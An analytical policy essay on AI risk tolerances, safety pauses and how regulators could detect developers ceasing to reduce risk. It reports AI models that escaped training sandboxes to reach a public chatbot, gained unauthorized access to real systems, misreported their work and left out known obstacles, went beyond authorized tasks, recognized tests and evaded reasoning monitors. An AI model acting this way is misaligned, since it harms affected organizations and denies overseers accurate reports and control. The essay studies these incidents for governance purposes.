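OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which now checks all output from its most capable models when they train with tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

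On 20 September another OpenAI model, which should have been offline during training, found a gap in the network's address system and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's later disclosure, reports that the halt lasted 11 days.

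A few days after that incident, OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

In July, Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during outside tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and that some were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic had also acted before any of these incidents became public. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check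 them. It found faults in more than 10 percent of them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in September that the company had delayed its Muse model by several months for safety testing and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is the weakest of the examples because he gave few details.

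Most of these facts come from the companies, which benefit from looking careful. OpenAI's delay at least had a visible result. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1.

The pauses are evidence that developers will interrupt their work to get back to a standard they have chosen, but much weaker evidence that they would keep reducing risk once they had met it. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. Anthropic set "exit criteria" for each team it had reassigned, and by early summer most teams had met them and could return to their earlier work. A few weeks later, Anthropic discovered that its models had reached real systems through outside tests, which the spring security work had largely overlooked.

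OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the company is maintaining a level of alignment instead of improving on it. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the last model released before it, on most of these tests. GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, even though OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for poor communication with users. However, the figures don't compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1, so OpenAI may have fixed much of what was wrong with GPT-6.1.

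### The developer's own losses

The closest AI equivalent of a meltdown is an escape like the one in July, which harmed another company but also set OpenAI's research back by weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a direct reason to prevent further escapes. If a catastrophic loss of control would begin with the same failures on a larger scale, preventing small escapes also reduces the risk of a catastrophic one. A terrorist might use a model to make a biological weapon without any small accidents happening first, so this incentive does little to prevent such an attack.

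The incentive is also too small for the largest harms. Zuckerberg argues that legal liability pushes developers to be careful, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If an accident killed a million people and each life were valued at $10 million, a little less than US agencies use, the harm would be $10 trillion, eight times the most that OpenAI's owners could lose. In the earlier one-firm model, the developer would take eight times the risk it would take if it bore the whole loss.

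That calculation assumes that courts would make the company pay and that its managers consider the whole range of outcomes. The managers might take more care than the calculation implies, since they and their families could be among the victims. But that concern would lead each manager to weigh only a few lives out of a million.

### What customers want

A customer would notice the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. A business doesn't want an agent that edits files it should have left alone and then gives a false account of what it did. Zuckerberg generalizes from this, arguing that people will reject agents that act against their intentions, so alignment and trust will increasingly separate the successful companies from the rest. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also argued at a conference the same month that market pressure would hold companies accountable.

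Customers also want things that can conflict with safety. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making Astra more persistent with difficult tasks and preventing it from taking unauthorized actions. An agent that stops to ask permission is safer but slower. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes a sharper conflict, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on the model's hacking abilities would also block legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to find their own weak points before attackers did.

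Customers also have little influence over models they never use. Both escapes at OpenAI happened inside its research program, and OpenAI has noted that a model with advanced hacking skills could do harm during development as well as after release. The market argument is therefore fairly strong for everyday reliability but weak for misuse by a few dangerous customers and for accidents during training.

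### Staff, investors and the public

Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 to concerns from the company's own researchers. Researchers know about problems that regulators and customers cannot see, and they would be hard to replace if they left. In November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarized an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees reported that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control. Both companies were debating whether to keep future models in the lab or stop training stronger ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them.

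Neither company committed itself to such a limit. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy that defines the "Critical" level, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can reject its advice. In a dispute over safeguards, worried researchers could cite an approved tolerance if the estimated risk exceeded it, and managers could answer that the government had accepted the risk if the estimate was within it.

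There is less evidence about investors. GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic was due to go public, while OpenAI was raising money. Investors lose money if a company has a scandal, but also if it falls behind. None of the accounts of the 2026 pauses attributes one to investors, and Bloomberg describes the two companies as competing hard for business customers.

Public pressure rose after the incidents. A report published by Rep. Lieu's office describes lawmakers' calls for action, including a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the Astra delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Public pressure depends on news, as it did in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. It is unclear how much would last through several years without incidents, or whether an official approval would make people stop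 paying attention sooner.

### Policies that let developers do less

Competition can reduce safety effort even without an approved risk tolerance. Axios notes that in a February 2026 policy update, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead.

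Anthropic nevertheless froze its training environments two months after it dropped the pledge, and paused the riskier ones in the summer. These measures fell far short of the pause it had once promised, but they show that a company can weaken its written policy while increasing its safety work. The August post distinguishes between pacing inside one company, which Anthropic says it can do alone, and pacing across the industry, which needs coordination to prevent a race to the bottom. According to Rai, in September OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined calls for slower development.

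OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI's website still included a summary of the clause in June 2026, and in August the company promised to revise the framework.

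The clause links OpenAI's safeguards to those of the least careful rival that has a dangerous model. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks half. OpenAI could argue that anyone it refuses would go to the competitor, so reducing its own blocking to 60 percent would add hardly any risk. GovAI was worried about this reasoning about marginal risk. If a third company blocked only 20 percent, OpenAI could use the same argument to weaken its safeguards further.

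Another provision limits this kind of slide. OpenAI judges whether a model gives a novice dangerous help with biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as rivals release better models, though the safeguards it triggers can still weaken.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also warned that the company's adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks in April 2025, and now handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations.

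An approved tolerance could prevent some of these retreats. If a government set and enforced an absolute limit, a developer could not use a rival's bad behavior to justify exceeding it. A limit on marginal risk would not have this effect, because the accepted level of risk would rise as rivals released riskier models.

### What an approval might have changed in 2026

The table is conjecture, because nobody can observe what these companies would have done under an approved tolerance. It assumes a loose tolerance, such as the proposed 1 percent a month, and a company whose own risk estimate was well below it.

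| Decision | What prompted it | Would approval have made it less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | A real break-in and a possibly "Critical" model | Probably not, because nobody would have trusted the company's old estimate |
| OpenAI's September pause | A limited escape to a public chatbot | Somewhat; the company could have stopped only the affected run |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorized actions in tests | Slightly; customers would have disliked these faults anyway |
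| Anthropic's April freeze | Flawed training environments, before the public incidents | Somewhat, although the flaws also made its models worse products |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Unauthorized access to real systems | Probably not |
| Meta's delay of Muse | Liability and users' trust, in Zuckerberg's account | Considerably, if approval protected the company from lawsuits |

Approval would have mattered most for precautions against problems that had not yet occurred, and least after a serious incident, which would undermine the estimate on which the approval rests. Approval seems most likely to have affected Meta's delay, because Zuckerberg cited liability as a reason for care, and the medical-device cases showed that official approval can remove much of a company's liability.

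A strict tolerance could have had the opposite effect. If the government had set its limit low enough that these companies exceeded it, the pauses might have been compulsory and might have come before the incidents.

### A fixed limit on a growing hazard

A paper mill that makes the same product in the same way creates roughly the same amount of waste each year, so once it has installed enough treatment equipment to meet its limit, it can mostly just maintain that equipment. But an AI developer's unmitigated risk, meaning the risk it would pose without safeguards, rises each time it replaces its models with stronger ones.

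Nobody has measured how fast this risk grows, but suppose it doubles every six months. Over a year it would grow fourfold, so the safeguards would have to become four times as effective to keep the remaining risk constant. The table follows a developer that starts at an approved level of 0.01 percent a year. It uses the cost formula from the one-firm model, in which each halving of risk costs about $35 million a year.

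| Time | Unmitigated yearly risk | Reduction needed to stay at 0.01% | Yearly cost of safety | Risk if safeguards do not improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.1% | 10-fold | $115 million | 0.01% |
| After 1 year | 0.4% | 40-fold | $184 million | 0.04% |
| After 2 years | 1.6% | 160-fold | $254 million | 0.16% |
| After 3 years | 6.4% | 640-fold | $323 million | 0.64% |

The developer can stop reducing its risk, but it must keep increasing its safety effort to stay within a fixed tolerance, as long as somebody enforces the tolerance and can estimate the risk. If each halving cost twice as much as the one before, the total cost would grow much faster and reach about $7.4 billion in the third year.

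Both companies' accounts suggest that the hazard is growing. Anthropic wrote that by April its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. In a later assessment of the July incidents, it wrote that alignment and security must "mature faster than capabilities advance". OpenAI has said that its safeguards must stay ahead of the risks. A developer already at its approved tolerance only has to keep pace with the hazard, which is less than either company says is needed. thezvi applies similar reasoning to the GPT-6.2 results: if the tests get harder to trust and the models more capable, an unchanged score means that safety has fallen behind.

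The arithmetic fails under several conditions, and some of them are likely.

Under a loose limit, a developer may not need to improve its safeguards for years. If the approved level in the example were 1 percent a year instead of 0.01 percent, the developer could leave its safeguards unchanged and take more than three years to reach the limit. It would use up its margin without deciding to lower its standards. This is a more plausible route to drift than deliberately cutting safeguards, as a factory might turn down its water treatment.

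A developer also no longer needs to increase its safety effort if capabilities stop growing. This might happen because it runs out of computing power or decides to sell its present models for longer. Its hazard would then resemble the paper mill's, and it would have similar reasons to stop at the limit.

Safety could also become cheaper faster than the hazard grows. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. If such help halved the price of safety every year, the costs in the table would fall from $115 million to $92 million, then $63 million, then $40 million, while the developer's risk stayed at 0.01 percent. As in the one-firm model, the developer would keep the savings instead of using them to reduce risk further.

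Even when safety spending rises, it may rise more slowly than revenue. If revenue doubled every year, it would be eight times as large after three years, while safety spending in the table would be less than three times as large. The share of revenue spent on safety would fall by almost two-thirds.

Estimated risk might also fail to track actual risk. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not show how badly its models would behave in the outside tests. If a government judged risk by a fixed set of such tests, a developer's measured risk could stay flat while its actual risk rose.

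Finally, the developer might be unable to keep up at any price it could afford. A government would then have to either make it stop training stronger models or raise the limit. In a race with another country, raising the limit might look easier.

### Would they stop at the line?

One reason to think AI developers would stop at an approved level is how they treat levels they have set themselves. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, the company may deploy a model once the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" with a suitable margin. OpenAI doesn't promise in the framework to look for further reductions. Anthropic's teams went back to their normal work when they met their exit criteria. Extra caution uses computing power that a competitor would spend on a better product, and buyers can't see a reduction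 in catastrophic risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. An official number would make stopping easier to defend, because the company could cite the government's judgment instead of its own when staff, journalists or a court asked why it had not done more.

An opponent would first point out that developers spent money on safety in 2026 that no law required. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed, and acknowledged that these requirements slowed the company's releases. OpenAI also keeps its *Preparedness Framework* separate from the document it wrote for regulators, in part to cover practices that go beyond the law. A developer that doesn't know its true risk has good reason to leave a wide margin, and each new model can reveal a danger that the last estimate missed. Some leaders may also want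 to do more than competition allows. A limit enforced on every company would let them do so without losing customers, much as Laufer's two companies earned more when a rule bound them both.

The second case is more convincing for dangers that also make a product unreliable or halt a developer's own research. An agent that ignores its instructions is a commercial problem at any level of catastrophic risk, so developers would probably keep working to fix it even when risk is below the approved tolerance. The first case is stronger for safeguards that protect only outsiders, such as measures to stop a skilled attacker from misusing a model, because these annoy legitimate customers and bring in no revenue. It is also stronger for long-term research into controlling much more capable systems.

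Monitoring lies between the two. It caught the September escape within 15 minutes, but it takes up computing power that the company could use for research or sell to customers. If the government had accepted the company's risk and a year passed without an incident, somebody would probably propose less monitoring.

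## How to tell that a developer has stopped reducing risk

Anyone checking whether a developer has stopped reducing risk has to rely on estimates of the risk and on records of what the developer does. Catastrophes are too rare to show it, because a careful developer and a careless one will both get through almost every year without one. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of catastrophe was no higher than one in 10,000, an observer would need about 30,000 developer-years without one, or 6,000 years of watching five developers. Confirming the AI Futures Project's much looser figure of 1 percent a month would still take five developers five years without a catastrophe, and each would have replaced its models many times by then.

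### Where the estimates come from

Most risk estimates start with capability tests, which measure how well a model performs a dangerous task or a harmless one like it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and leave out the harm that would follow if safeguards failed. Testers may also give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

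Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the document published with the new model, reports that recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of the company's automated tests of AI research skill. Anthropic did not run those tests on the new model. Its judgment that the model cannot replace its researchers rests mostly on what staff saw when they worked with it.

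Converting a test score into a risk requires an estimate of what people would do with the model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made such estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimated these factors without AI, then how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given problem on a standard hacking test. A computer combined random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

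For example, 100 groups that each try 20 times a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised the four factors by 20, 50, 60 and 25 percent, the total would reach $72 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who overestimated every factor by 80 percent would overstate the total about tenfold.

Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the factors for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. One specialist gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the specialists' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. As a result, the two groups'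 estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate, because attacks are common and victims report many of them. Caputo and colleagues think the severity of a loss of control is much harder to estimate, and they warn that numerical estimates of some AI risks have "unacceptably large error bars". *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining scenarios with numbers, notes that nobody can list all the relevant catastrophes in advance. An estimate that adds up known scenarios will therefore tend to be too low by an unknown amount.

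### How an approved number could bend the estimate

A developer above an approved tolerance can lower its estimate instead of its risk, without lying. Its analysts choose which scenarios to include, which experts to ask and how to summarize the answers. In the ransomware study, the specialists' estimates had such a long upper tail that the mean lay above the middle half of them. If the estimates followed the log-normal curve used earlier for the assessor's error, the mean would be at least 2.5 times the median. Reporting the median instead of the mean would then lower the developer's estimate by 60 percent or more. The mean is the right figure to compare with a tolerance, because it includes the chance that the risk is far worse than most experts think.

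A developer can also raise a risk threshold that it set itself. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold, CB-2, for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic raised this threshold while calling the change a clarification. If so, a model that falls below the new threshold might still have met the old one. This is one critic's reading of a technical definition, but a regulator would have to check whether the threshold had risen whenever a developer reworded its criteria.

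A hidden error in risk estimates does more damage than a visible one because it gives the developer no reason to keep a safety margin. The developer that earlier aimed for a fifth of the approved level was guarding only against variation between estimates. Suppose the assessor uses the same scenarios and experts every year, and the method always understates the risk tenfold. The yearly estimates will agree closely, so the developer can settle at a reported 0.009 percent under a limit of 0.01 percent with little chance of a reported breach, while its true risk is 0.09 percent.

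Such errors can last a long time. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap that it had missed for eleven months in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. It then retroactively worsened its rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic reported this error without being forced to, but a developer close to an official limit would have had more reason to keep quiet.

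### Signs of a stall

The table lists five things a regulator could look for, what to measure, and which of the three versions of the ceiling argument each would support.

| Sign | What to measure | False alarms | Version it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates bunch just under the line | Share of estimates between half the line and the line, compared with the share expected without an approval | A strict limit brought risky developers down to it; safeguards come in large steps | Firms stop at the line |
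| Safeguards disappear after an estimate falls | Share of dangerous requests blocked, using the same requests before and after | A more accurate filter blocks fewer harmless requests | Firms drift up to the line |
| The margin goes into capability or speed | Estimated risk, safeguards and days of testing at each release | The stronger model is used for safety research; testing became faster | Firms drift up to the line |
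| Safety spending falls as a share of the total | Computing power and staff time for safety, divided by the company's total | Safety became cheaper; revenue jumped | Firms stop at the line |
| Nobody revises the approved number | Model generations and new safety methods since the last revision | The level is still strict enough; legislators are slow | The regulator loses its grounds for asking for more |

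A flat risk estimate is not on the list because safety work can continue while risk stays flat, as in Gan's scenario. Risk can also rise while the estimate stays flat. The risk models of Murray and colleagues use test scores as input, so their estimates stop rising once a model solves every problem on the test, even if later models are more dangerous.

### How a bunching test works

Investigators group the reported risk estimates into intervals by size and count the estimates in each. They fit a smooth curve to the counts for intervals well away from the approved level and use it to predict the counts just below and just above that level. If many more estimates than predicted fall just below the level, and fewer than predicted fall just above it, developers are probably adjusting something to stay under it. Investigators can't tell from this test whether developers are adjusting their risk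 or their estimates.

The test needs a lot of data. Suppose that a fifth of developers would report an estimate between half the line and the line if no government had approved a level, and that approval raises that share to three-fifths. Suppose also that investigators want no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

| Independent estimates | Number that must fall just under the line | Chance of detecting the bunching |
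|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 4 | 34% |
| 20 | 8 | 98% |

With five developers, investigators would miss strong bunching two times out of three. Collecting four estimates from each developer would not solve this, because successive estimates from one company share the same experts and assumptions, so the 20 estimates would not be independent.

The assumed one-fifth is also a guess. For paper mills, hundreds of readings away from the limit show the ordinary spread, and the researchers who caught coal operators faking dust samples knew how dust varies in a real mine. For AI, the best substitute would be each developer's estimates from before the approval, provided that its method had not changed. Investigators would also have to decide how far below the limit to look, since a developer that kept a fivefold margin against noise would have estimates at a fifth of the limit, and the test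 would miss it. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out safety margins when they apply their own thresholds, so a narrower window may be reasonable.

Nobody can run the test on ratings expressed in words, which is how Anthropic reports this risk.

### What the public record shows

In September, Anthropic loosened one safeguard by letting anyone use Fable 5.1, the general-use version of its new model, to search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 had restricted. Elsewhere it widened its safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, and it accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. The loosening does not match the warning sign, because the model's hacking ability had risen, so a fall in estimated risk could not have prompted it. Anthropic also gave the model stronger biological safeguards than its weaker models, even though it judged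 the model to be below CB-2. That counts against the claim that developers do only what their thresholds require. To find out whether users can do more harm with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, an outsider would have to try the same dangerous requests on both.

Model 2, an internal Anthropic system, shows how hard it is to identify margin spending. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it appears to be more powerful than the company's best released models and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release it. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives its score on a test of substituting for the company's researchers as 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent on what appears to be the same test. Model 2 is closer to that threshold than Mythos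 5, but any improved model would be. The smaller gap would suggest margin spending only if Anthropic relied on the stronger model without adding safeguards or spent less time on testing. Holding the model back from customers is evidence of caution, though thezvi notes that it may just be too specialized to sell.

Safety spending is hard to track from outside because companies choose which figure to report and what total to compare it with. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that date. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to this. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips. More recent figures, such as OpenAI's for the cost of its monitoring,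 each cover only one point in time, so they cannot show a trend.

Outside graders track developers over time, but they grade practices rather than risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a C in December 2024 and a C+ in both July and December 2025, while OpenAI rose from D+ to C to C+. Anthropic's unchanged grade between July and December 2025 may not mean that its progress stalled, because the institute changed its indicators between editions and a company can do more safety work without moving up a grade.

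### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that its models' own misbehavior will contribute to a catastrophe. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By the spring it was rating the risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*. It repeated this in July for Claude Opus 5, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. In September, it rated the risk for Mythos 5.1 "low rather than very low".

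The July and September ratings appear to use the same scale, since both describe catastrophic risk from a misaligned model and "low rather than very low" only makes sense on a single scale. But they cover different models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, that model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and its rating rested on the one Anthropic had already given Fable 5. The September rating was for a model that advanced the company's frontier. Neither the summary of the September card nor its description of the threat gives a probability for "low" or "very low", so readers can't tell from them whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

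A one-word change can also correct a mistake. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the rating in the summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the section it summarized. The September change was deliberate, because Anthropic had already raised the rating in its August report and gave a reason for it.

The rating rose to "low" because uncertainty grew after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July covered tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least some of the behavior therefore predated the July rating, which was probably too low when Anthropic published it. Most of the rise looks like a correction to the estimate, though there is some sign that risk also increased,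 since Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times higher than Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's tests of covert ability.

Anthropic was pausing training and moving engineers to security work during the same months, so the ratings do not show a stall in effort. They do show how a coarse scale can hide a gradual rise in risk. The company reported for months that the risk was higher than before, but the rating stayed at "very low". If a government had approved "low" as the tolerance, even the September change would have used up margin without breaking any rule.

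Anthropic revises its risk estimates often. After its February *Risk Report* (2026), it planned a new report every three to six months, and the next came out in August. thezvi objects that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, which he considers a long lag at the current pace. But revising an estimate doesn't update the level of risk that counts as acceptable. A regulator could receive a new estimate every month and still compare it with the same outdated number for years, as the NRC has done with its 1986 safety goals.

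### What an auditor could check

Someone with no special access can see when a government last revised a tolerance, compare successive versions of a company's policy, and test each released model's safeguards with the same set of requests. The last check is the weakest. Ziosi and colleagues report that tests limited to a model's outputs tend to miss risks, and outsiders can't test models that a company only uses internally.

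Checking for the other signs requires the company's cooperation. An auditor needs accounts and computing logs to measure safety spending, and the calculations behind an estimate to see whether its assumptions changed. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports but gives the full text to an internal review team and some outside reviewers. In the August report, it redacted many of the indicators of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

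Outside reviewers often see only some of the relevant evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had ten business days of access to assess Mythos 5.1's research abilities before release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR stated that it was not verifying compliance with any of the company's thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues write that in many supposedly external audits the developer chooses and pays the assessor, sets the scope, and may be able to block publication of bad results. An assessor working under those conditions is unlikely to look hard for signs that the developer has stopped reducing risk.

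An auditor with enough access could separate a fall in risk from a change in method by applying the old method to the new system. Suppose a developer updates its risk model, and its estimate drops from 0.02 percent for the old system to 0.008 percent for the new one. If the old method gives 0.018 percent for the new system, the reported fall is 60 percent but the like-for-like fall is only 10 percent. Anthropic already does something similar for capability, recalculating its older models' scores whenever it changes the tests behind its index. An auditor could ask a developer to recalculate its risk estimates in the same way and to share earlier drafts, which would show whether it changed its assumptions before or after it saw that it had exceeded its risk tolerance.

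## How to write a tolerance that keeps risk falling

An auditor can find a stall in risk reduction only after it has begun. But the people who write a tolerance can remove much of the reason for a stall, starting with what the number covers.

### What the number applies to

Suppose a government caps the probability of catastrophe at one in 10,000 for each new model release. If the industry makes 20 releases a year, it will make 200 in ten years. The chance that at least one of them leads to a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2 percent, even though every release met the limit. The table applies the same one in 10,000 cap to other units.

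| One in 10,000 for | Assumed activity | Chance of catastrophe over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each release | 20 releases a year | 2.0% |
| Each release | 60 releases a year | 5.8% |
| Each developer, each year | 5 developers | 0.5% |
| Each developer, each year | 20 developers | 2.0% |
| The whole industry, each year | Any | 0.1% |

These totals assume that each release or year adds its own separate risk. They would be lower if many models shared one dangerous flaw.

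A limit per release is easy to apply, because a company already makes a decision at each release and a regulator can check the risk estimate behind it. But total risk rises with the pace of releases, so the industry's risk can grow much higher while every company obeys the law. A developer could also split one upgrade into three releases and claim the allowance three times. A limit on releases also would not cover testing and training, when OpenAI's models escaped in 2026.

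A yearly limit on each developer covers those activities too. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies a similar limit to hazardous sites. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure covers everything one company controls at one location, so the owner of a chemical works cannot get ten allowances by dividing it into ten small plants. An equivalent limit for AI would cover all of a company's training runs, internal use and released models, including those of its subsidiaries. Total risk would still grow with the number of developers.

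Only an industry-wide limit caps the total risk that the public bears. No company can obey such a limit alone, so the government has to divide it into shares, as the AI Futures Project did when it spread its 40 percent over three companies. The government also has to reserve a share for new companies, or it will later have to shut them out or cut the shares of established developers. It should not let companies trade their shares, because those far below their limits would then sell the unused part, as Horowitz expected of water polluters.

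The law can combine these units by setting an industry-wide total, binding each developer to a yearly share, and requiring a new estimate of the developer's yearly risk before each release.

The number also has to fit the range of dangers it covers. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give an example from US rocket launches. Regulators used to cap the risks from debris, toxic release and blast at 30 in a million each, then replaced the three caps with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. A drafter who allows one in 10,000 each for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control allows about three in 10,000 in total.

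It is safer to count all the harm that a year's activities cause, whenever it occurs. Koessler and colleagues suggest a 12-month period but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a limit on harm within the year would miss the harm from such a weapon. If the limit counts only marginal risk, the law should fix the baseline at a named year, as OpenAI does for biology, so that competitors' releases cannot raise it.

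### A duty to go below the limit

A risk limit gives a developer no reason to reduce risk any further once it is met, whatever unit the limit uses. British law provides a reason through the duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

In Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal ruled for the widow of a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to the legal charity CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. Timber already supported half the length of the section that fell, and making the rest safe would have cost little compared with the danger.

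Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. To be excused, the owner must show "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 used the same words, "reasonably practicable", to limit employers' general duties.

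The numbers came later, after Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE (1988) did so for nuclear plants, and in 2001 extended the approach to all the hazards it regulates. Above an upper boundary, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below a lower boundary, it is "broadly acceptable". In between, it is "tolerable", which HSE explains means that society is willing to live with the risk for its benefits as long as somebody is controlling it properly, not that the risk is acceptable. An AI law that called its limit "tolerable" in this sense would make it harder for a developer to claim that the government had accepted its risk.

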